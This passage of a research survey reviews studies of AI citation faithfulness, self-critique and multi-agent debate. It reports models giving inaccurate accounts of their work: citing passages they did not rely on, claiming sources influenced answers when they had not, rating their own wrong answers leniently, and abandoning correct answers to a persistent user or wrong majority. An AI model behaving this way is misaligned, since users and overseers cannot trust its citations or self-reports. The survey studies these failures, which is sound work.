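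In an audit, Onweller and colleagues found that for the closed models, at least 94% of cited links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages often lacked the specific facts they were cited for. Support also fell as agents searched more. When the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited pages fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the drop to information overload. The scoring may also contribute, because their software assigns a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. If longer reports have more of these sentences, some of the failures will be claims that the source was never meant to support.

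Venkit and colleagues report that 97.5% of the relevant statements from Perplexity's deep-research mode were not supported by any listed source. This figure is doubtful because they also report that 58% of the mode's citations were accurate. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question. GPT-5's deep-research mode got the best results, and GPT-5 was also the judge.

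Some audits have found much higher rates of support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites rates on one benchmark of 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) describes a study by Xu and colleagues that found insufficient support for only about 11% of 98,020 claims. According to Agnoli and colleagues, that study also examined AI Overviews, but with simpler questions outside medicine and a different judge. The questions and the judge affect the results so much that no single rate can describe AI citations in general.

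Model judges can help find claims to recheck. For *GANDR* (2026), a system that answers legal questions, two people with legal training labelled 148 claims without seeing the model judge's verdicts. The judge flagged 87.5% of the claims they considered doubtful, and 80.2% of its flags matched their labels. It couldn't flag claims that the software had dropped while splitting the answer into claims.

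### Citations that come after the answer

In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments, ChatGPT answered from memory, and a search program then attached the best-matching passage to each statement. These passages fully supported 26.7% of the statements, although the answers could not have depended on them. Giving ChatGPT retrieved passages before it answered raised this share to 73.6%, but the responses contained only slightly more of the reference answers (40.4%, against 38.3% from memory).

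A model given the passages may also answer from memory and then cite a passage that agrees. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. For example, a model that already knows the capital of Germany could write "Berlin" without using any source, then cite a passage that says the same. That citation would look exactly like one the model had relied on. They count a citation as faithful only if the passage supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

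One test for post-rationalisation is to add a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and run the model again. Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from documents, cited the altered passage for the phrase in 12% of cases when the passage was random. The rate was 57% for relevant passages it had not cited before, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

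Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When they added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary. Citations moved like this for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for 3% on a set that used other web pages.

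They also showed how the test can give misleading results. They added words to passages that the model was already citing elsewhere in its answer. When they counted citations anywhere in the answer, the citation rate was 79% to 90%. Without the added words it was 100%, because they had chosen passages that the model already cited. When they counted only citations for the same statement, the rate fell to 11% to 20%.

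Other researchers had trained three search agents from the same Qwen model, rewarding them for right answers. These agents were no more faithful by this measure, as one would expect, since the rewards ignored citations. The study was large enough that it would probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points.

These experiments are good evidence that a few matching words can attract a citation, but weaker evidence that the answers came from memory, because the article about Ledger was in the input both times and the model may have got the name from it. Khan and Bhuyan add that a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite one that now contains its words. However, evidence from inside a model supports the experimenters' interpretation. Van Dort and Heuss traced how one retrieval model cites and, according to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific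 Literature?*, found that its decision to attach a citation is separable from whether the passage was the source of the statement.

Removing a passage tests more directly whether an answer depends on it. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would change its decision most, then removed each document in turn. The model picked the right one on only 26% of 200 questions. Some misses may be near-ties, since removing one of two documents that make the same point might change little.

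*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) reports a similar problem. A model credited a passage with influencing its answer in 98% of cases where it had, but also in 65% of cases where it hadn't. Training the model on comparisons of this kind reduced the false credits to between 21% and 38%, but also reduced the true ones to between 86% and 92%. A model can learn to report its use of sources more faithfully, at least on this benchmark.

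### When the source contradicts the model's memory

An answer that depends on a source can be wrong because the source is wrong. Venkit and colleagues cite ClashEval, a 2024 study in which models adopted incorrect retrieved text over their own correct knowledge more than 60% of the time. Suppose a model would have named the right year for a treaty, but reads a passage with the wrong year and repeats it. The answer is false, yet its citation passes every test described so far, because the passage entails the answer and the answer depends on the passage.

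Misinformation in a model's sources doesn't always change its answers. One experiment in *Did the Model Use That?* mixed misinformation with accurate documents. The misinformation changed only between five and eight answers, too few to analyse. The accurate documents may have kept the model from being misled, or the model may have been better than the 2024 models at resisting bad sources.

No fixed rule for choosing between retrieved passages and a model's memory will work. A model needs the passages to answer questions about events after its training. But if it can correctly give the safe dose of a common drug from memory, and changes its answer because of one bad page, the search has made the answer worse.

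### Whether writing a rationale helps

Someone still has to judge whether the evidence supports a claim, and it seems natural to have a model explain its reasons before giving a verdict. Dougrez-Lewis, Akhter and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Assessing the Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* with RECV, a benchmark of 1,500 claims from Wikipedia, online statements about climate, and social media rumours. Each claim is paired with evidence, and the model has to decide whether the evidence supports or refutes it. The correct verdicts came from existing labels.

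The table gives each model's score without a rationale and then with one, using prompts with no worked examples. The score is the average of the F1 values for the two verdicts, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Wikipedia | Climate | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.85 → 0.89 | 0.80 → 0.74 | 0.73 → 0.74 |
| GPT-4 | 0.86 → 0.88 | 0.87 → 0.78 | 0.69 → 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 → 0.89 | 0.84 → 0.79 | 0.72 → 0.74 |

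Rationales helped a little on the Wikipedia claims, where the evidence is usually a single sentence, and hurt every model on the climate claims. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues say that they hurt on the rumours too, but these scores went up slightly. (With worked examples in the prompt, Claude's score on rumours fell and the other two rose.)

The models did much worse when the evidence made a claim plausible without proving it. On the climate claims, they got 49% of these abductive cases wrong on average, compared with 16% of the deductive ones. One example pairs the claim that recent climate change on Pluto is probably seasonal with evidence about seasons on Neptune. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues count this as support because Pluto is near Neptune and probably has similar seasons, which is a weak reason. A model that writes out its reasons may detect that the evidence is about the wrong planet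 and, with only two verdicts available, answer "refuted". This could explain some of the harm from rationales, though the researchers didn't test it.

These are old models, and a reasoning model would write out its reasons anyway. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) shows that newer models still misjudge what evidence supports, though it doesn't compare verdicts with and without rationales. The researchers gave six systems a set of papers and asked whether anyone had already studied a given question. The systems described a paper as a near match 38 times, and independent checks rejected 26 of those descriptions. With so few cases, the true error rate is very uncertain.

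### What a supporting passage leaves open

An entailment classifier tests whether a claim would be true if the cited passage were true. A reader wants to know how likely the claim is to be true given that a web page contains it, which also depends on how often pages like that one are right. If they are right nine times in ten, even a perfectly cited claim has only about a 90% chance of being true. CRIT partly addresses this by having a model rate the credibility of each source, which citation recall and precision don't measure. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, has its judge give one verdict on whether the cited source supports a claim and another on whether all the available evidence does. The judge is not allowed to use the additional evidence to make up for a bad citation.

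Passages can also mislead by being incomplete. A health page might print "Antibiotics cure the flu" as a heading and explain 200 words later that this is a myth. A system that splits pages into 100-word passages could retrieve the heading without the explanation, and a classifier would then accept a citation to it. A source may also be accurate but unsuitable, as when a model uses a study of adults to answer a question about a child. *When fluency outpaces provenance* therefore treats a source's adequacy for the reader's purpose as a separate question from whether it exists and whether it supports the claim.

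In their audit, Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an AI Overview's sources supported its statements and how accurate it was. GPT-4.1 graded the Overviews against criteria that doctors had written. Overviews with no citations scored about the same for accuracy and completeness (40.4%) as those with citations (39.2%). Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Google's model may answer mostly from memory and find citations afterwards, but other explanations, such as poor sources, also fit their data.

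Retrieval still lets people check an answer against its sources, which they can't do when a model answers from memory. When a parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, an AI Overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the pages it cited included that advice. The parent could have found that out by opening them. But Agnoli and colleagues cite evidence that people who see an AI Overview rarely check it against its sources.

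## Self-critique: whether a model can find and repair its own errors

People rarely check an AI answer against its sources, so it would be useful if models could catch their own mistakes. Self-critique means having a model examine its own answer and revise it. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, describe a loop that requires no extra training:

1. The model answers the question.
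2. The same model reads its answer and writes feedback on it.
3. The model rewrites the answer, using the feedback.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the feedback finds nothing left to fix, or for at most four rounds.

In one of their examples, a model writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to *N* one at a time. The model's feedback is that this is slow and that the program could use the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2 instead. The model then rewrites the program with the formula.

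### When revising pays off

Revision can spoil right answers as well as repair wrong ones. Suppose a share *a* of the first answers is right, and revision spoils a share *b* of the right answers and repairs a share *f* of the wrong ones. The new accuracy is

$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)f$$

In one example, a model's first answers are right 70% of the time (*a* = 0.70), and revision spoils 10% of the right answers (*b* = 0.10) and repairs 20% of the wrong ones (*f* = 0.20). Of 100 answers, revision spoils 7 of the 70 right ones and repairs 6 of the 30 wrong ones, leaving 69 right. Accuracy falls by one percentage point, even though the model repairs wrong answers at twice the rate at which it spoils right ones.

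To come out ahead, the model has to repair more answers than it spoils, so (1 − *a*)*f* must be greater than *ab*. This is the same as

$$\frac{f}{b} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

Revision raises accuracy only if *f*, the share of wrong answers it corrects, is large enough relative to *b*, the share of right answers it makes wrong. If 70% of first answers are right, *f* has to be more than 2.33 times *b*. If 95% are right, it has to be more than 19 times *b*. A model that is usually right therefore gains from revision only if it almost always leaves its right answers alone.

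The formula measures only whether the answer is correct, so none of these numbers change if a revision replaces a bad argument for a right answer with a good one.

### Two studies from 2023

Madaan and colleagues reported large gains on most of their seven tasks. For example, judges preferred GPT-4's revised chat replies to the originals in 74.6% of cases. Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported that revision lowered scores on maths and common-sense questions. The experiments used up to two rounds of revision, with and without an answer key to tell the model when to stop.

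| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with answer key | Revised, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Some other early studies that reported success used an answer key this way. The loop stops as soon as the answer matches the key, so *b* is zero and the score can't fall. Even guessing would look like self-correction. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. A program that replaced each of GPT-3.5's wrong answers with a random guess at another option, and guessed once more if that failed, would have scored about 88%.

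Without the key, the model has to decide for itself whether to change anything. One GSM8K problem asks how much Terry spends over 30 days on two yogurts a day, at four for $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75. The next prompt told it to find problems with its answer, and it claimed to have found one and changed the answer to a wrong one. This prompt practically asks for a mistake, but more neutral wording didn't solve the problem. With three different feedback prompts, GPT-4-Turbo's score on 200 GSM8K questions fell from 91.5% to between 88% and 91% after one round. (The smallest of these drops is a single question.)

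Weak first prompts explain another part of the gains. In one of Madaan and colleagues' tasks, the model had to write text that used all of 20 to 30 given concepts. Their first prompt didn't clearly ask for all of them, while the feedback step looked for missing ones. Revision raised the share of concepts that ChatGPT included from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt and got 81.8% without revision. Adding revision lowered this to 75.1%.

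The two studies' results are closer on maths, where Madaan and colleagues found gains of at most 0.2 percentage points. ChatGPT got about a quarter of the problems wrong, but its feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. Gains exceeded 5 points when an outside source told the model which answers were wrong.

Many of the large gains in *Self-Refine* were in tone. In one example, a user mentions an interest in table tennis, and the first reply says only that it's a great way to socialise and stay active. The revised reply describes the skills the game needs and asks whether the user has played before. It is friendlier and more helpful, but the first reply contained no claim that needed correcting or supporting. *Self-Refine* also made programs faster, which is a more substantial improvement and was measured by an automatic test. The share of programs that GPT-4 sped up rose from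 27.3% to 36.0%.

### Finding errors and fixing them

Self-critique requires a model to find a mistake and fix it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these abilities separately. They collected 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 had written for tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, and labelled the first faulty step, if any, in each. People without special expertise labelled four of the five tasks and agreed almost perfectly with one another. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, picked the right step or correctly reported no mistake in only 52.9% of cases.

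In one chain of thought, a model sorts the words "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". The fourth step omits "hypochlorite", so it doesn't support the final answer, which has all four words in the right order. A critic that checked only the answer would miss the error.

To test error repair, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the location of its first mistake and had it continue from there. It repaired between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when it restarted from a random step. On the shuffled objects task, it repaired 43.9% of wrong answers but made 6.7% of right ones wrong. They point out that these rates would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. By the formula above, the break-even point is 87%. That figure is rough because the test included only 45 right answers, three of which PaLM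 2 made wrong.

These results suggested that finding mistakes was the main obstacle. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to locate the error in a wrong solution even when they had a correct solution to compare it with.

*CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 models on answering questions, judging answers and correcting them. Models that were better at one were generally better at the others. GPT-4 answered 74.3% of the questions correctly and scored 86.0 (F1, out of 100) for identifying wrong answers, while GPT-3.5 answered 62.7% correctly and scored 59.9. Random guessing would have scored 50.8. The small model Phi-2 was an exception, answering more questions correctly than a model twelve times its size but scoring only 25.8 for identifying wrong answers.

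Lin and colleagues also had models correct only the wrong drafts in a set written by several models. GPT-3.5 finished with 61.2% of the answers right, slightly less than when it answered the questions from scratch, even though the right drafts were left unchanged. Reading a wrong answer may have led it to repeat the mistake.

The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* concluded that self-correction can work with reliable outside feedback or after large-scale training.

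### Training models to correct themselves

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to answer maths problems twice. Between attempts, they told the model that its first answer might contain an error, but not whether it did. Before training, accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. After training with their method, SCoRe, it rose from 60.0% to 64.4%.

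Their figures imply that *b*, the share of right answers spoiled, fell from 30% to 2.3%, while *f*, the share of wrong answers repaired, rose from 9.7% to 14.5%. Most of the benefit came from spoiling fewer right answers. With the new *b* and the old *f*, accuracy on the second attempt would still have been about 62.5%.

Ordinary reward training doesn't achieve this, because a model can earn the full reward by giving its best answer first and never changing it. SCoRe first trains the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the original model would write. It then trains both, with a bonus of

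$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number. Repairing an answer earns α and spoiling one costs α. In one of their examples, the trained model first reduces 192 to 1 when it needs the remainder after division by 7. On its second attempt it gets 3, which is right. Here both the answer and the support for it improved, but the reward depended only on the answer.

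Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Critic-CoT*, trained Llama-3-70B to judge each step of a solution and restart from the first faulty one. They collected critiques from GPT-4-Turbo and filtered them against the answer key. For wrong solutions, they kept only critiques that found a faulty step and led to the right answer. For solutions that reached the right answer, they kept only critiques that found no fault. This saves paying people to label steps, but it also teaches the critic to approve a bad argument whenever the answer is right, such as a word-sorting solution that omits "hypochlorite" from one step but ends with the correct list.

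Training the model to critique mainly improved its first answers. On 500 competition problems, the accuracy of those answers rose from 50.4% to 57.6%, and revision then added 0.2 points, or one problem. On GSM8K, revision added 1.6 points.

Reasoning models do much of their checking inside a single chain of thought, where they often write "Wait" and go back over a step. This makes a separate round of critique less necessary and harder to study, because the first answer a user sees may already be a revision.

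### Training a model to grade its own proofs

To check a proof, a model has to criticise the argument, because there may be no final answer to check. DeepSeek's proof-writing model initially tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate model could easily find flaws. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained it to judge its own work more accurately.

Shao and colleagues started with a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Experts had scored a set of proofs, and the verifier received more reward the closer its scores were to theirs. But a verifier can give a bad proof the right score while listing faults that don't exist, so they trained another model to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. Adding this model's verdict to the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's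 analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as judged by the same checking model.

The proof writer then had to produce a proof and grade it. Its reward, for output in the right format, was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,q$$

where *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* is the writer's own score, and *q* is the quality of its self-analysis. If a proof is worthless (*s* = 0) and the writer gives it full marks, the reward is 0. If the writer admits that it is worthless and explains why accurately, the reward is 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate analysis earns 1. The writer therefore gains something by admitting failure, but much more by fixing the proof.

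On shortlisted olympiad problems, the model's proofs improved as it had more rounds to revise them, up to seven. Since a proof is an argument for a claim, the revisions improved the support for the model's claims. However, the same verifier that had supplied the rewards also judged these proofs. Human experts graded the best proofs from a larger search, which began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof. They found that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and they gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the top human score was 90. The proofs were clearly good, but the experts' grades don't show how much of that was due to self-critique and how much to the number of attempts.

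### Errors in a model's own text

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models miss errors in their own text that they catch elsewhere. In one version of each test, the user's message contained an error, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and the model wrote a reply. In the other, the same error appeared at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. Tsui defines the blind spot as

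$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate is lower for its own errors than for the user's. For example, a model that recovered from 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own would have a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot was 64.5% for fourteen open non-reasoning models, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the answers with an answer key.

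Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often fix the error but did not do so without the prompt. Tsui attributes this to their training examples, which rarely show anyone making a mistake and correcting it. Reasoning models, whose training data contain many such corrections, had little or no blind spot. One version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning corrected its own errors slightly more often (91.6%) than the user's (88.9%).

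This experiment uses planted errors, many of which the model would never have made. When Tsui presented models' real errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models seem to have missed most of their real errors because they couldn't recognise them, whether the errors were presented as their own or the user's.

A small study of a newer model found little difference between reviewing work in the session that produced it and in a new one. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 programs and documents that it had generated, containing 150 planted errors. It scored 27.1 (F1, out of 100) in the original session and 28.6 in a new one, a difference that could easily be chance. The model also couldn't see the original request in the new session, which might have offset some of the benefit of starting a new one. Song excluded one run because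 its records were unreliable and could not fully verify the others.

### Shared blind spots and easy checks

One objection to self-critique is that a model checks its answer with the same knowledge it used to write it. A model that has wrongly learned that antibiotics cure the flu will write that they do, then approve the sentence. *Verification Mirage* (2026) provides direct evidence of this kind of problem. Six models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged the wrong answers of all six. Every model accepted its own wrong answers more often than those of other models, even after a statistical adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how easily each model's errors were accepted.

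Shared blind spots are one possible explanation, but a judge might also respond to a familiar style. Models can also favour their own work for reasons unrelated to its content. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that they rate their own earlier output more favourably than identical output attributed to another model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, the effect reversed when the judges rated how feasible a proposal was. Hiding who wrote an answer might reduce favouritism, but it can't give the critic knowledge that the writer lacked. Using a different model as the critic may help more. In Song's study, adding a review by a different model caught more errors than adding a second review by the same one.

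The best reply to the objection is that checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. Solving a satisfiability (SAT) problem means finding true-or-false values for a set of variables that meet every condition in a list, where a condition might be "A or B is true". With 50 variables there are about 10<sup>15</sup> combinations, but anyone can check a proposed one by going through the list once.

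*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on SAT and other tasks without outside feedback. In the table, BBEH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of expert-level questions. The middle columns show the paper's results converted into *b* and *f*.

| Model and test | First answers right | Right answers spoiled (*b*) | Wrong answers repaired (*f*) | Right after revision |
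|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 0% | 73% | 93.6% |
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 6% | 50% | 65.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 38% | 20% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 3% | 25% | 85.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE multiple choice | 13.5% | 63% | 17% | 20.0% |

On SAT, the models corrected most or many of their wrong answers and changed very few right answers to wrong ones. On BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 38% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its score fell slightly. DeepSeek lost an even larger share of its right answers on HLE, but its score still rose because it had so few to lose. Its first score was so low that guessing again might account for much of the gain.

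Within BBEH, revision tended to help more on the tasks that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated as easier to verify. Revision raised the pooled scores of the five models on every benchmark, so the 2023 finding that self-correction makes reasoning worse no longer holds in general. But Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with other uses of the extra computation, such as taking the most common of several answers.

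It is less clear whether stronger models are better at repairing their mistakes. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding that weaker models correct a larger share of their errors, because stronger models make deeper errors. In Stav and colleagues' results, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest of the five models on BBEH, had the lowest repair rate on open-ended questions, at 9%, but the second highest on multiple-choice questions.

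## Debate: whether opposing arguments expose weak support

Self-critique makes one model both author and critic, and people aren't good at combining those jobs either. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with others. On their theory, people put little effort into their own arguments, because an audience will object to weak ones, but they examine other people's arguments strictly to avoid being misled. Someone thinking alone tends to collect reasons for what they already believe. This bias becomes useful in a group whose members disagree but all want the right answer, because each member argues for one view and the others look for its faults.

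The master's dissertation *Social Reasoning in Machines* (Pecher, 2026) cites research on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle that about 90% of individuals get wrong. Small groups get it right 70% to 80% of the time, as long as at least one member sees the answer.

Researchers use "debate" for two setups. In an exchange, several models read each other's answers, revise their own, and then agree or vote. In a judged debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who usually knows less than they do picks one.

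### Exchanging answers

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Du, Li and colleagues had several copies of ChatGPT answer a question separately. Each copy then received the others' answers and working, and was asked to use them as advice and give an updated answer. This could continue for several rounds, and the copies usually ended up agreeing.

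One example asks how many gems are in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy correctly answered 595, and the other answered 225. After reading the correct working, the second copy changed its answer to 560, then to 595 in the next round.

The table gives the share of right answers with three copies and two rounds.

| Method | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
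|---|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| One answer, then self-critique | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Majority vote | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Exchange | 81.8% | 85.0% |

On GSM8K, debate's 4-point lead over voting is about as large as the stated uncertainty in each figure. But Du and colleagues also found cases where every copy of the model started with a wrong answer and debate led to the right one. Voting can't do this because it only chooses among the initial answers.

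An exchange between copies of a model takes a lot of compute, since every copy answers again in each round. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) cites a fairer comparison from Huang and colleagues' 2023 paper on self-correction, in which the exchange did no better than a majority vote using the same number of model responses.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, gave voting a handicap. Five copies of a small model each answered once and voted, while the exchange had further rounds before its vote. With two further rounds, the exchange used three times as many answers. These are the average scores on seven benchmarks:

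| Model | One answer | Exchange, two rounds | Vote, no exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.3% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, voting's lead comes entirely from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the exchange scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the exchange averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. Llama did better with voting on five of the seven benchmarks. Voting at least matched the exchange with a third of the compute, so it is the sensible default for questions with short answers.

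Choi and colleagues also found a possible source of error in earlier studies. The program that extracts the final answer from each response can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. With the extraction method from Du and colleagues' work, Qwen scored 75.3% on GSM8K with debate and 67.0% with voting. When the prompt required a standard format, debate scored 88.7% and voting scored 94.0%. This doesn't show that the same thing happened with ChatGPT in 2023, but some of the benefit credited to debate may have come from answers that were easier to extract.

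### Why an exchange might not help on average

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for their results. They represent each debater's beliefs as weights on the possible answers. A debater gives an answer with a probability proportional to its weight, then adds 1 to an answer's weight each time it reads a response (its own included) that gives that answer. Suppose the right answer has weight *a*, the wrong answers have total weight *b*, and *c* of the *n* responses are right. The debater's new chance of answering correctly is

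$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{a + c}{a + b + n}$$

Suppose three debaters each start with a weight of 2 on the right answer and 1 on a single wrong answer, so each is right with probability 2/3. All three answer, then each reads all three responses.

| Right responses | Probability | New chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8/27 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 12/27 | 4/6 |
| 1 | 6/27 | 3/6 |
| 0 | 1/27 | 2/6 |

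The average of the new chances, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 2/3. Some groups move towards the truth and others away from it, and the two effects cancel. A process whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale.

A vote on the first responses does better, because at least two of the three are right with probability 20/27, or 74%. If the debaters exchange answers once and then vote on their new responses, this probability falls to 72%, because the exchange makes the debaters more alike and so more likely to be wrong together.

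The result requires each debater's belief to equal the average belief of the debaters whose answers it reads. This holds if all debaters start with the same beliefs and read every answer. It can fail if three debaters are arranged in a line, so that the middle one reads all three answers but each end one reads only its own and the middle one's. Suppose each starts with a weight of 1 on the right answer and 1 on a wrong one, and only one of the end debaters answers correctly. The middle debater's chance of being right then falls to 40%, and after the next round it averages 39.4%.

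A more important assumption is that debaters count answers and ignore the reasons for them. A proof and a guess each add 1 to the count for their answer. If debaters found good reasons more convincing than bad ones, right answers would tend to gain weight and the result wouldn't hold. So the theorem can't show that arguments make no difference, because it assumes they don't. It does show that an exchange is worthwhile only if it makes debaters more likely to move towards right answers than away from them.

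On most of the benchmarks, the debaters' average accuracy stayed fairly level from round to round, as the theory predicts. But Qwen answered 81.4% of the arithmetic questions correctly when working alone, and its copies averaged only 54.0% after one round of exchange. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 87.1% to 77.4%. The theory doesn't predict these drops. Formatting failures may explain some of them, because the group's vote on arithmetic was still right much more often than its average member.

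### Giving up right answers

Models may also be too willing to agree. In *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) read debate transcripts and found that debaters often dropped a right answer for another debater's wrong but confident one. When two answers differed, debaters preferred the one with the longer explanation, even if its logic was weak. In debates among three copies of Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, 28% included at least one round of this copying.

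To fix this, they used a stricter prompt that requires each debater to say why its own answer could be wrong, name a flaw in each of two other debaters' explanations, and add a new reasoning step if it changes its answer. They report that this reduced copying and improved accuracy. They then trained single models on the transcripts, mainly rewarding answers that matched the group's final answer. On GSM-Plus, a harder version of GSM8K, this training raised the accuracy of six models by an average of 8.9 percentage points. It needs no answer key, but it will reward a model for repeating a mistake the whole group shares.

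When Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop debaters from abandoning right answers, Qwen scored 68.3% on formal logic after five rounds, up from 50.0% without this intervention. The key isn't available in real use, so they also tried having debaters keep any answer that matched the majority. Across the seven benchmarks, this raised the average score after two rounds from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the score from a simple vote.

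Exchanging criticism may work better between different models. Pecher had four models from three companies, with 3 billion to 675 billion parameters, answer 100 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, and prompted every model to look for flaws in the others' answers. Scores generally rose over four rounds, but not when the criticism was irrelevant or when each model revised its answers alone. Groups of four identical models didn't improve, whether the models were small, medium or large.

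This fits Mercier and Sperber's theory, but the weaker models could have improved by copying the stronger ones. None of Pecher's ten experiments compares the exchange with a vote among the same models. For ten of the questions, Pecher also checked by hand whether valid criticism led to right answers. Revised answers were right about 90% of the time after valid criticism and 53% of the time after invalid criticism. However, Pecher counted any criticism that favoured the right answer as valid, even if its argument was terrible, so the check doesn't measure how well the arguments supported the answers.

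Mixed groups made mistakes too. Models that had started with the right answer often switched to a wrong one when the majority was wrong. In a few runs, Qwen3 Coder gradually persuaded the whole group that Mistral Large was a Qwen3 Coder model, even though the transcript clearly showed Mistral Large's name.

A persistent user can have the same effect as a wrong majority. In *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, Wang, Yue and Sun (2023) took questions that ChatGPT had answered correctly and had a second copy of ChatGPT play a user who believed a wrong solution. After giving their solutions, the two discussed the question for two rounds. A case counted as a failure if they ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. ChatGPT also summarised the conversations to determine whether this had happened.

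Each conversation ran twice, once with ChatGPT speaking first and once with the user speaking first. On GSM8K, ChatGPT gave up its right answer in at least one version for 41.6% of the problems. The rate was 22.8% on the common-sense questions of StrategyQA and 79.2% on the logic problems of PrOntoQA. Uncertainty explains little of this, because the GSM8K rate was still 35.1% for problems that ChatGPT had got right in all nine extra attempts. GPT-4 gave up right answers less often, but still at a considerable rate.

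Those rates are for models from early 2023. Later models still change their answers in response to criticism, as in Chang and Geng's *RAudit*, and to a professor's supposed opinion, as in Young's hint experiments. Neither study repeats the 2023 conversations, so they can't show how much models have improved at defending a right answer against an argument.

### Making debaters more combative

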